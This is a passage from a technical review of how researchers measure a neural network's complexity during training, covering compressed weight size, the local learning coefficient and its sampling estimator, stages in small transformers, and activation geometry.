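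The networks in the main experiment had two kinds of regularization in addition to weight decay: weight noise and an entropy penalty. The amount of information a weight can store can be estimated as the logarithm of the ratio of its range to its precision. For example, a weight between 0 and 1 that matters to three decimal places holds about 10 bits. Weight decay narrows the range, but a small weight can still store information in its later decimal places, so the noise is there to limit the precision.

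Weight noise limits the precision of the weights instead. At each step, the network computes its outputs and gradients with random noise added to every weight, and the optimizer applies those gradients to the noise-free weights. This keeps the network from relying on details finer than the noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 for addition and multiplication and 0.001 for the other tasks.

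The entropy penalty targets information spread across many weights by penalizing spectral entropy, the logarithm of a weight matrix's effective rank. (*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* uses the same name for a quantity computed from activations.) Networks trained with the noise, the penalty and weight decay had the lowest effective ranks and the smallest files, smaller than with weight decay alone. This result follows partly from the setup, because the training penalizes high effective rank and the compression algorithm exploits low rank. The experiments also don't separate the effect of the noise from that of the penalty.

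Even these files were too large to guarantee anything about test error. The guarantee that DeMoss and colleagues use adds roughly √(K/2n) to the training error, where K is the complexity and n is the number of examples. For addition, K would have to be below about 5,100 bits for the guarantee to be informative. Judging by the layer sizes, the one-layer network has about 226,000 weights, or 7.2 million bits at 32 bits each. Compressing them 30 to 40 times leaves around 200,000 bits, over ten times the length of the lookup table of training answers. The generalizing network's measured complexity is therefore low only relative to its complexity earlier in training.

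### What an upper bound can show

Suppose the smallest compressed file takes 300,000 bits at memorization and 200,000 at the end of training. The final network can then be described in 200,000 bits, but the earlier one might also have a 200,000-bit description that the compression algorithm failed to find. A drop in file size can mean that the weights became simpler, or only that they changed into a form the algorithm compresses better.

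Strictly speaking, Kolmogorov complexity can't explain the rise and fall in the compressed size of the weights. A training script with a fixed random seed is a short program that regenerates every checkpoint of a reproducible run, and for modular arithmetic it can generate the data too. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is therefore never much more than the length of the script, even during memorization. The compressed size changes because it measures the best description that uses only low-rank matrices, coarse rounding and repeated patterns. These changes are still informative as long as the compression method stays the same throughout the run.

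#### The choice of tolerance

Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7. A freshly initialized network has a loss near that value, so with ε = 1 the algorithm can usually set all the network's weights to zero and still accept the result. Part of the later rise in complexity comes from the network starting to fit the data.

Once the loss is near zero, ε = 1 allows a replacement network that typically gives the correct answer a probability of only 37%. The file may then describe a much less accurate network than the trained one. The test also does not include held-out examples, on which the two networks could differ even more.

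One way to choose ε, based on MDL, is to minimize the total message length. Raising the average loss by 1 adds 1.44 bits per example, or about 3,700 bits for 2,554 examples, so it is worthwhile only if it shortens the file by more than that. When DeMoss and colleagues varied ε, larger values gave smaller files, as expected, but file size still rose and then fell during training.

#### The choice of compressor

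The choice of compressor matters more. Without the low-rank step, rounding alone produced files about twice as large. Their sizes still rose and fell in the networks trained with noise and the entropy penalty, but not for addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay alone. A flat curve may therefore mean only that the compressor is too weak.

*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) estimates the complexity of the weights without checking the loss. The method rounds each weight to 8 bits and groups the bits by position, so that the first bits of all the weights form one plane, the second bits another, and so on. It then cuts each plane into 4 × 4 blocks and looks up each block's complexity in a table built by simulating many small programs. A block counts as simple if many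 of the programs output it. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of table for their 48-layer transformer, with weights sorted into four levels.

In a small network learning arithmetic modulo 97, this measure stayed high until the validation loss reached zero, after about 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). It then kept falling. In a network classifying images of clothing, the measure rose as the network began to overfit. The size of the raw weights after compression with gzip, another standard program, did not track learning.

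The measured complexity depends heavily on how the method treats extreme weights. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found that, across 100 trained image models, the median complexity of the first plane was 89% of that of random weights when they clipped weights at the 99.9th percentile, 78% when they clipped at the 99.99th, and 35% without clipping. A few very large weights stretch the rounding scale, so most of the others fall into the same few levels. If such outliers appear during training, the network can look simpler for that reason alone.

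The continued fall after generalization also affects the claim that compression coincides with the jump in accuracy, which *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) disputes. The paper found that the rank of the embedding settled after the jump, and that this took roughly as many additional steps as the network had taken to grok. Rank and file size are different measures, however, so this doesn't directly contradict the results of DeMoss and colleagues.

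#### Codes that never send the weights

Prequential coding sends the training labels in blocks, without compressing the weights. The sender and receiver both train the same network on the blocks sent so far and use it to predict the next one. At the end, the receiver can train the final model without any further information. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports that this method compressed the labels well, while sending compressed networks did not.

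*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) plots the loss against the number of examples and takes the model's share of the message to be the area between that curve and its final level. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) studies a similar quantity, the difference between the length of the whole message and the length of the answers when encoded with the final model. Computing these quantities requires repeated training on growing datasets, so they describe a training method and its data and can't show whether the network became simpler between two checkpoints of the same run.

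### Counting linear pieces instead of bits

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, measure the function instead of the weights. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of its input space, and the number of regions is a measure of its complexity. Their linear mapping number extends this idea to smooth activation functions:

1. Take two inputs and move from one to the other in a straight line, recording the outputs at 21 evenly spaced points.
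2. For each output, compute r², which is 1 if the output changes along a straight line and 0 if it traces a symmetric parabola. Average over the outputs.
3. Repeat for every pair of inputs and put the results in a matrix.
4. Compute the effective rank of this matrix, which is the linear mapping number.

If the inputs form three equal groups, with perfectly linear behaviour within each group and r² = 0 between groups, the score is 3. A purely linear network always scores 1, however large its weights are.

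Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks with weight decay on addition modulo 31, on combining permutations of four objects, and on digit-by-digit XOR of two five-digit binary numbers. In all three tasks, the linear mapping number fell steadily between memorization and generalization. During this period, its relationship with the test loss was nearly linear, while that of the weight norm was more complicated.

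On XOR, the number rose from about 15 to about 20 after the network had generalized, then fell a second time. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between two correct methods. For each of the five digits, it can handle all four input pairs separately, giving 5 × 4 = 20 cases, or treat (0, 1) and (1, 0) as the same, giving 5 × 3 = 15. These counts fit the turning points well, but Liu and colleagues did not examine the circuits to confirm the explanation. If they are right, a network can become more complex and then simpler again while already giving correct answers.

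The result depends on the layer where the measurement starts. Liu and colleagues measured the part of the network from the first hidden layer to the output. In modular addition, measurements starting from the embedding or the second hidden layer levelled off soon after memorization and did not show the later change.

### Compressibility and the local learning coefficient

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the number of bits each weight needs to the local learning coefficient (LLC), the measure based on the volume of nearby low-loss weights. Rounding puts the weights on a grid, which can be coarse if many nearby settings work equally well. Let λ now stand for the LLC, d for the number of weights and h for the grid spacing. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly ε^λ, and a grid cell has a volume of h^d. Setting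 the two equal gives

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

If ε = 1/256, then log₂(1/ε) = 8. A model with two weights and an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum has λ = 1, so its weights need 8 bits in total. If one weight has no effect on the loss, λ is 1/2 and 4 bits are enough. This argument is informal, because a cell with the right volume can still extend outside a long, narrow valley. Urdshals and colleagues also prove that, for n examples from a source the model can represent exactly, some two-part code exceeds the ideal message length by only about λ·log n.

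They tested the relationship on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. This number increased almost linearly with the estimated LLC over much of training, with an R² of at least 0.98 for the checkpoints included in the fit. Other limits on the loss increase gave similar curves.

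This is weaker evidence than the R² suggests, because both quantities mostly increase during training, and any two steadily increasing quantities will be correlated. Urdshals and colleagues also left some checkpoints out of the fits. Other kinds of compression gave less regular results. Low-rank approximation mostly followed the LLC, but the curve flattened late in training for the largest model. The results for removing attention heads were too uneven to compare.

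The models became harder to compress as training went on, the opposite of what happens in grokking. Yet in four Pythia models, Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found that the complexity of the first bit-plane was nearly flat at first and fell as the loss levelled off. The two methods can give different results because the first measures how precisely the weights must be stored to preserve the loss, while the second measures how patterned the bits are, regardless of the loss.

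In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate a volume directly, as the probability that a randomly initialized network behaves like the trained one. A lower probability means a longer description. Descriptions grew longer during language-model training, and overfit networks had longer descriptions than networks that generalized well. For the 31-million-weight Pythia model, the estimated probability was one in 10 to the power of 360 million. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits needed to store each weight in full, so this upper bound on description length is very loose.

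### The smallest norm and the shortest program

Any code for weights has to assign short descriptions to some networks and long ones to others, and the choice can seem arbitrary. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that asymptotically optimal codes exist for transformers. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, shows that for one class of networks the weight norm already comes close to measuring program length:

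smallest ‖θ‖² / δ² ≈ K / log₂ K

Here θ is the list of weights, each a multiple of a fixed step δ, and K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the function the network computes. The minimum is over all networks that compute that function, and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows.

The proof uses the fact that each nonzero weight has a size of at least δ, so the left side is at least k, the number of nonzero weights. Listing their positions takes about log₂ k bits each, so a network with a small norm has a short description. Conversely, the choice of which weights are nonzero can encode a program, at about log₂ K bits per nonzero weight. A program of a million bits would need roughly 50,000 weights of size δ.

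The theorem requires a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly and has unlimited memory, unlike the fixed-depth networks in the grokking experiments. It also requires a fixed precision δ, and with ordinary 32-bit weights δ is so small that the norm gives a very loose bound on complexity. Finally, the theorem holds only in the limit of very complex functions, so it doesn't give a usable number for modular addition.

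The theorem also concerns only the smallest possible norm, and Musat doesn't analyse whether training reaches it. A network can compute a simple function with weights far larger than necessary, so the theorem is compatible with the networks that grokked while their norms rose.

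## Estimating the local learning coefficient across training

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how precisely a network's weights have to be set. Two networks can have the same loss even if almost any small change to the weights raises the loss in one, while many changes make no difference in the other. A lower LLC means the weights need less precision and the network is simpler. Measuring it doesn't require knowing the learned algorithm, as restricted loss does, or using a compression program, as file size does. But researchers can't calculate the LLC for a large network, so they estimate it by sampling, and the sampler's settings affect the estimate.

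### The volume of nearby low-loss weights

Take a minimum of the loss and a small ball of weight settings around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings in the ball whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is the LLC, not weight decay. The constant c does not affect the LLC. The multiplicity m is 1 in most simple cases, which removes the last factor.

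With a single weight w, the volume is a length. If the loss is w², the weights with loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4.

| Loss | Length at ε = 0.01 | Length at ε = 0.0001 | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| 100w² | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.2 | 1/4 |
| 0 (unused weight) | whole ball | whole ball | 0 |

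The loss 100w² is much steeper than w², but as a loss threshold is lowered, the interval of w with loss below it shrinks in the same proportion for both, so they have the same LLC. Hoogland and colleagues therefore advise against picturing the LLC as the width of a basin.

The contributions of independent directions to the LLC add up. With d ordinary quadratic directions, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so the LLC is d/2, the highest value possible for d weights. For w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, the LLC is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. Losses with the same Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, can have different LLCs. For both w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴, every second derivative is zero at the origin, but the LLC is 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the second.

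The LLC also does not detect some kinds of simplification. In the two-weight network with w₁w₂ = 1, the loss at every point on the curve is quadratic across the curve and flat along it. The LLC is therefore 1/2 at both (2, 0.5) and (1, 1), although drifting from the first to the second lowers the weight norm and the curvature. For the same reason, rescaling a ReLU unit, which can mislead someone who tracks the weight norm, does not change the LLC. The rescaling multiplies the low-loss volume by a constant, which changes c but not λ.

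The size of the ball matters if other solutions lie nearby. According to *Almost Bayesian* (2025), enlarging the ball cannot raise the LLC, because a region's LLC is the lowest of any point in it. A ball that is too large can therefore give the LLC of a simpler nearby solution.

### Free energy and Murfet's prediction

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings give the same function. The theory describes Bayesian learning, which doesn't follow a single path through the weights. It gives every setting a probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Most of the probability ends up in the region with the lowest free energy. For a region around a minimum with average loss L, and n samples, the free energy is approximately

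F ≈ n·L + λ·ln n

Suppose the number of samples n is a million, so ln n is 13.8, and two regions have the same loss but LLCs that differ by 20. Their free energies differ by 20 × 13.8 = 276, so the simpler region is e²⁷⁶, or about 10¹²⁰, times as probable. But if the simpler region's loss were 0.000276 higher, the two would be equally probable, because the formula multiplies the loss by n. With 1,000 samples, its loss would have to be 0.138 higher. Accuracy therefore matters more relative to simplicity as the data grow, and Bayesian learning usually moves from a simple, inaccurate solution to a more complex and accurate one.

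In mid-2023 the mathematician Daniel Murfet, who helped develop the LLC estimator, used the formula to predict another kind of transition, in which the loss stays roughly constant while the LLC falls. He expected to see it in some stages of neural network training, because free energy also falls if λ decreases while the loss stays the same. Hoogland and colleagues, including Murfet, later found three stages that they linked to this idea.

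The formula does not prove that SGD behaves this way. A Bayesian learner weighs all regions at once, but SGD occupies one point and takes short steps, so it may never reach a simpler region. Also, n is the number of samples, not training steps. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes Bayesian learning as the best-understood method for such models and treats taking the endpoint of an SGD run as a different method. Hoogland and colleagues also point out that if two regions have the same loss, an ideal Bayesian learner shouldn't settle in the more complex one first and move to the simpler one later. If SGD does make that move, the cause may be something absent from Bayesian learning, such as the drifts from weight decay and gradient noise.

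Small models provide some evidence for the analogy. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studied small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Both Bayesian learning and SGD moved abruptly between ways of encoding the input, and the estimated LLC changed at the same time.

### Sampling around a checkpoint

Nobody can directly measure a volume in millions of dimensions, so *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced an estimator that samples weights near a checkpoint and measures how much the loss rises. A small rise indicates that most nearby changes to the weights are harmless.

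The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with added random noise. If w* is the checkpoint and s the sampler's step size, each step is

w ← w − (s/2)·[nβ·∇L(w) + γ·(w − w*)] + noise

where the noise has a variance of s for each weight. The gradient term pulls the weights toward lower loss, and the γ term pulls them back toward the checkpoint. The procedure is as follows:

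1. Compute the loss at the checkpoint.
2. Start a chain of SGLD steps there and record the loss at each step.
3. Average the recorded losses and subtract the checkpoint's loss.
4. Multiply the result by nβ.
5. Repeat with several independent chains and average the results.

Multiplying the excess loss by nβ turns it into a count of directions. When the sampler has settled and γ is negligible, a quadratic direction adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss and a w⁴ direction adds 1/(4nβ). Multiplying these by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4, the exact LLCs of the two directions. For example, with nβ = 100, a bowl with three quadratic directions has an average excess loss of 0.015, which gives an estimate of 1.5.

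#### Temperature, localization and step size

Hoogland and colleagues used this method on the small language model and the regression transformer from the first section. Urdshals and colleagues used a variant with a separate step size for each weight on the Pythia language models. Their settings differ widely:

| Setting | Language model | Regression transformer | Pythia models |
|---|---|---|---|
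| Chains | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Steps per chain | 200 | 5,000 | 100–200 |
| Inverse temperature, nβ | 21.7 | 66.7 | 30 |
| Localization, γ | 100 | 13.3 | 300 |
| Step size, s | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.000003–0.001 |

The theory recommends β = 1/ln n. The language model had 5 million training samples, which would make nβ about 324,000. The gradient term would then be so strong that s would have to be tiny, and the chains would need far more steps to explore. Hoogland and colleagues therefore replace n with the sampler's batch size m. For the language model, m was 100, and 100/ln 100 = 21.7. (For the regression transformer, the same rule would give 148, but they used 66.7.)

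Lowering nβ raises the sampling temperature, so the sampler reaches higher losses and misses the finer features of the loss landscape. The choice of nβ affects the LLC estimate in practice, although in theory multiplying by nβ should cancel the effect. Urdshals and colleagues say the estimates are at best meaningful up to this effect. LLC values from different settings are therefore not comparable, and a curve over training requires the same settings at every checkpoint.

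Localization has a similar effect. If γ is too low, the chain can escape to a better solution. If it is too high, the chain hardly explores. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula for quadratic losses that shows how much this matters. In the notation used here, a direction with curvature μ contributes

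½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

Each direction with positive curvature contributes 1/2 to the exact LLC. With the language model's settings, its contribution to the estimate is 0.498 at a curvature of 1,000, 0.25 at 4.6, and 0.011 at 0.1. The estimator mostly counts directions whose curvature is above γ/nβ, here about 4.6. The estimate can therefore fall because some weights no longer affect the loss, or only because the loss has become less sensitive to them.

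The step size s should be large enough for each chain to settle within its steps, but small enough to avoid numerical instability. Hoogland and colleagues chose their settings by trying a grid of values, then checked those settings at earlier checkpoints, because settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier.

#### Signs of a bad estimate

The most useful check is to plot the running estimate of each chain against the number of sampling steps. A good estimate levels off. There are three common failures:

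- **The estimate explodes.** The gradient term is too large for the step size. Lowering s or nβ helps.
- **The estimate is still rising at the end.** The chain hasn't had time to explore. It needs more steps or a larger s.
- **The estimate drops suddenly or becomes negative.** The chain has found weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint. Raising γ or lowering s helps.

In the autoencoder study, a badly chosen step size sometimes let the sampler move to a different, better solution. Smaller steps reduced this problem but required longer chains. The step size was chosen by hand for each group of solutions so that most of the chains passed a check. Each chain ran for 10,000 steps.

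Using the same random noise and batches at every checkpoint makes the LLC curve smoother but hides some of the sampling error, so it is worth repeating the whole estimate with other seeds. For the regression transformer, the standard deviation between repeated estimates averaged 4.2 over training.

The estimate can still be wrong when the plot is level. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that SGLD isn't guaranteed to converge in this use, and that convergence is hard to judge when the true value is unknown. Its algorithm finds the exact LLC of any polynomial loss with two weights, which provides small test cases. Exact values are also known for deep linear networks. For large transformers, the checks are indirect, such as testing whether networks with a higher LLC are harder to compress.

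Estimating the LLC across training can take longer than the training itself. Hoogland and colleagues trained their language model in about 6 hours on one A100 graphics processor, but estimating its LLC at all checkpoints took around 200 hours. For additional runs they used fewer chains, which reduced the time to about 2 hours per run on Google's TPU chips. Urdshals and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours on an H200 for a single estimate on the largest Pythia model they studied, which has 6.9 billion weights.

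#### Checkpoints that are not at a minimum

The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, but a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. The sampler can then move to parameters with lower loss, which lowers the estimate for reasons unrelated to complexity.

A simple calculation gives the size of this effect. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line with slope g in one direction. The downhill pull nβ·g balances the pull toward the checkpoint at a distance of nβ·g/γ. There the loss is lower by nβ·g²/γ, so the estimate changes by

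−(nβ)²·g²/γ

With the language model's settings, this is −4.7g². A slope of 0.58 would lower the estimate by 1.57, which is as much as the language model's LLC fell in the only stage where it decreased. Curvature along the slope would make the effect smaller. The size of the gradient, averaged over many batches, is therefore worth logging along with the LLC.

Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training when the localization was strong enough, but why this works is still an open problem. They suggest that the estimator might be measuring the LLC of a function other than the loss, one that does have a minimum at the checkpoint.

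### Ten stages in two transformers

The most detailed evidence for stages in which the LLC falls comes from these two networks. The language model had two layers of attention heads, no feed-forward blocks and about 3.4 million weights. It trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The regression transformer had 51,717 weights. Each input contained up to eight noisy examples of a linear rule with four coefficients. It trained for 500,000 steps, with new examples at each one, so it could not memorize a fixed training set.

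Hoogland and colleagues smoothed each LLC curve and divided training wherever the curve was level, which gave five stages for each network. They then looked for changes inside the network during each stage.

| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common phrases and starts using position |
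| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads learn to look at the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Learns to continue sequences seen earlier in the text |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns to predict zero for every input |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to infer the rule from the examples |
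| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Normalization weights before the output vanish |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Normalization weights in earlier layers shrink too |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing significant found |

The stage boundaries depend on how far apart the checkpoints are, how much smoothing the researchers apply, and whether they measure the slope against training time or its logarithm. However, the regression transformer went through the same five stages with all five random seeds. The language model went through its first four stages with every seed, but the fifth, LM5, split into smaller stages with three of them.

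#### LM3: a small fall while the loss is still dropping

LM3 is weak evidence for simplification at constant loss, because the loss fell by 0.09 per thousand steps, about twice as fast as in LM4, where the LLC rose. The drop in the LLC during LM3 was also small, only about 3% of its rise over the first two stages. The LLC dropped in every seed, so the drop is probably not random sampling error, but the slope of the loss could also have a consistent effect that appears in every seed.

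During LM3, part of an induction circuit formed, which lets a language model continue a sequence it has already seen. If "Dursley" has appeared once, the circuit helps the model complete the name after "D". It needs a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and a second-layer head that uses this information to find the earlier occurrence. The first-layer heads formed in LM3 and LM4, and the second-layer heads in LM4. The heads had already begun to read and write along shared directions in LM2, before their attention patterns changed. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may explain why the LLC fell during LM3, but they did not find the mechanism.

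Weight decay is unlikely to explain the fall by itself. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.05, it shrinks a weight by 0.005% per step. Over the 2,000 steps of LM3, weight decay alone would shrink a weight by about 10%.

The LLC also fell in a one-layer language model, between steps 400 and 900, while the model was learning which tokens follow each other. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate this drop closely.

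#### LR3 and LR4: a large fall while the loss barely changes

The regression transformer fits Murfet's prediction much better. Over the 280,000 steps of LR3 and LR4, its test loss fell by 0.12. Its LLC fell by 56.4, a third of its earlier rise. The drop in LLC is about three times the standard deviation between repeated estimates in LR3, and about ten times in LR4.

The clearest internal change was the collapse of the layer normalization weights. After rescaling the activations, a normalization layer multiplies each of the 64 internal dimensions by its own learned weight. In the last normalization layer, many of these weights and many of the output weights that follow them went to zero. In LR4 the collapse spread to earlier normalization layers, especially the one before the first attention block.

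This kind of collapse can lower the LLC because it stops other weights from affecting the model's output. If a dimension's normalization weight and bias are both zero, the output weight for that dimension can take any value without changing the output. Each quadratic direction that becomes completely free lowers the LLC by 1/2, so the fall of 44.1 in LR4 is equivalent to about 88 such directions.

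Other parts of the network also collapsed. From the end of LR2, the embedding, which turns inputs into internal vectors, nearly lost one of its five directions. That direction accounted for only 2.9% of the variation in the embedded activations, compared with about 24% for each of the others. Some attention heads came to attend to fixed positions whatever the input. But the arguments that these collapses lower the local learning coefficient strictly require weights or directions that are exactly zero, and Hoogland and colleagues don't know how much of the measured fall they explain.

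As the network simplified between about steps 75,000 and 130,000, it also got worse on unusually large inputs, drawn from distributions with a scale above about 3 (the training inputs had a scale of 1). It had improved on moderately large inputs earlier, in LR2. Over the same steps that it got worse on very large inputs, it kept improving on rules with unusually large coefficients. The LLC can therefore fall while predictions improve on one kind of unfamiliar data and worsen on another.

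#### Curvature can move the other way

Hoogland and colleagues also measured the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the regression transformer's Hessian. These curvature measures sometimes moved with the LLC and sometimes against it:

- Early in LR2, both rose.
- From about step 20,000, curvature fell while the LLC kept rising.
- In the first part of LR3, both fell.
- From about step 120,000, curvature rose while the LLC kept falling.

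The curvature measures showed only one of the four stage boundaries. This is evidence that the LLC contains information that total curvature does not, but comparing the LLC with the full list of curvatures would be a stronger test. For instance, if two curvatures change from 4 and 4 to 9 and 0, their total rises while the number of curved directions falls, even without w⁴ terms.

The collapse happened without weight decay or dropout. Li, Wen and Lyu predicted that Adam with label noise drifts toward solutions where the loss has curvature along fewer individual weights, and this drift is one possible cause. The regression transformer trained with Adam on noisy answers, and the drift would fit LR4, where curvature rose and the LLC fell. However, the theory assumes a constant learning rate, whereas the rate in this run rose until step 250,000 and then fell. Hoogland and colleagues did not test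 this explanation.

They say that a full theoretical account of the stages in which the LLC falls is an open problem. The theory of saddle-to-saddle dynamics describes only increases in complexity, and the free-energy formula shows only that a fall in the LLC would be favourable in Bayesian learning.

### One component at a time

An LLC for the whole network can hide opposite changes in its parts. The refined LLC avoids this by restricting the weights or the data. The weight-refined version lets the sampler move only the weights of one component, such as an attention head. The data-refined version measures the loss on a particular kind of data, such as computer code. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used these measures to distinguish attention heads with different roles in small transformers whose mechanisms were already known.

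Many components have an LLC that rises and later falls. Murfet compares this with brain development, in which the brain forms more connections than it will keep and then prunes some. One testable prediction is that if a component loses flexibility when its LLC falls, further training on new data should change it less than it would have before the fall. For now the comparison is only an analogy, because a lower LLC means by definition that the weights can move more freely without affecting the current loss, not that the network has removed connections.

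The LLCs of individual components also don't necessarily add up to their joint LLC. Ji and colleagues measured the eight attention heads in the first layer of a larger model, Pythia-1B. The joint estimate was 5.8% below the sum of the separate estimates, because changes to one head can partly cancel changes to another.

### Estimates for larger language models

The larger Pythia models have no clear counterpart to LR3 and LR4. Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000, and it rose smoothly in all the models except the three smallest, which have 14 to 70 million weights. Those exceptions are hard to interpret because training of the smallest model seems to have been unstable by step 90,000. Urdshals and colleagues left out later checkpoints for a similar reason, so their results don't show whether the LLC falls near the end of training. The estimates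 could also miss a brief dip between checkpoints, and one component could become simpler while the LLC of the whole model rises.

Ji and colleagues question whether such estimates are local. In Pythia-1B, they found the standard settings let the sampler move each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. When they made the localization strong enough to prevent this, the estimate mostly reflected the localization term instead of the loss.

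They therefore used a different method on each of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks). They made small random changes to one component at a time and checked that the predictions stayed nearly the same, with limits that included a change of at most 0.02 in accuracy and 0.1 in loss. They then estimated the LLC twice from the same changes, once with the actual loss and once with a purely quadratic approximation.

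The two results were almost identical. At one representative setting, the terms beyond the quadratic approximation made up only 0.032% of the estimate. In theory, the LLC can detect directions that curvature misses, such as those where the loss grows as w⁴, but in this model that ability barely affected the local estimates, which were essentially counts of curved directions.

Even that count depended on the sensitivity setting. The curvatures were spread over a wide range with no gap between large and small ones, so the number of directions counted always rose with a more sensitive setting. When Ji and colleagues raised nβ/γ (in units adjusted for the size of the weights) from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the count increased about fifteenfold. A claim that the LLC fell should therefore hold over a range of settings.

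#### Does the LLC detect new circuits?

Ji and colleagues also compared the LLC with a known circuit. They used a task in which the model has to choose the correct closing bracket for a nested sequence, and identified 26 components that contribute to the answer. They measured each component's importance by removing its output and recording how much the predictions changed. They did this at all 154 released checkpoints to see whether a component's geometry and its importance changed at the same time.

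Changes in the number of curved directions had a median rank correlation of 0.47 with changes in importance for the 118 components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for the 26 in the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important mainly by acting more strongly along directions that already matter. This increases the curvature along those directions without adding new curved ones. The LLC can therefore miss increases in the importance of the components a researcher is looking for.

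Total curvature did better, with a median correlation of 0.51 across all components. But much of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. Total curvature fell in every component during training, by a median factor of 9.4, and then rose late in the run. So a fall in one component's curvature is poor evidence that it has become simpler.

The standard, far-ranging sampler's estimate rose with the model's information about how far back the matching opening bracket was, with a correlation of 0.46. The careful local measurements missed this change. The sampler's estimate may therefore be useful for monitoring training even where it isn't a valid estimate of the LLC.

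These results come from one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, the ranking of components by LLC had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by importance on the bracket task. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was 0.16.

#### Is it more useful than simpler measurements?

The LLC can indicate that something has changed without anyone knowing where to look, and the researcher can then search for the cause. A plot of the layer normalization weights arguably shows the collapse in LR3 and LR4 more directly, and it takes almost no computation. But Murfet argues that a researcher could track thousands of quantities and would have had no reason to choose that one in advance.

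That argument is strongest for LR4, where the Hessian's trace showed no sign of simplification. It would be stronger if the LLC had revealed a change before other measurements did, or had predicted one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the current evidence as largely retrospective. Researchers estimate the LLC after training and match its changes to known events, and nobody has yet used it to predict a transition.

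## Measuring the geometry of a network's activations

A layer's activations form a cloud of points, with one point per input and one coordinate per unit. This cloud can become simpler in ways that the weights don't show directly, such as by gathering into tight clusters, flattening into fewer dimensions or closing into a ring. Researchers have measured all three changes, as well as how much information about the input a layer keeps.

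### Collecting the activations

Measuring the geometry starts with running the same inputs through the network at each saved checkpoint, with dropout switched off, and storing the chosen layer's output as a matrix with one row per input. In a transformer, the rows should always come from the same token position. The inputs, the number of inputs, the layer and the scaling have to stay fixed for the whole training run.

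Keeping one fixed set of training inputs and another of held-out inputs is useful because their activations can look very different. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, trained a network to recognize handwritten digits. When the network had just fitted its training images, it separated their classes well, but its activations for new images were still widely spread, and it misclassified many of them.

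The size of the activations can drift during training, which changes their variance even if their geometry stays the same. If every activation shrinks tenfold, for example, the variance falls a hundredfold. Sakamoto and Sato avoid this problem by dividing all activations by the largest activation norm. That norm is worth logging separately.

### The claim of a long compression phase

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) claimed that training has a short fitting phase, in which layers gain information about the label, and a much longer compression phase, in which they lose information about the input. They believed this compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit.

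They measured information in bits. If X is the input, Y the label and T a layer's activations, the two quantities are

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T)

where H(X) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the input, and H(X|T) is the uncertainty that remains once T is known. A plot of one quantity against the other is called the information plane.

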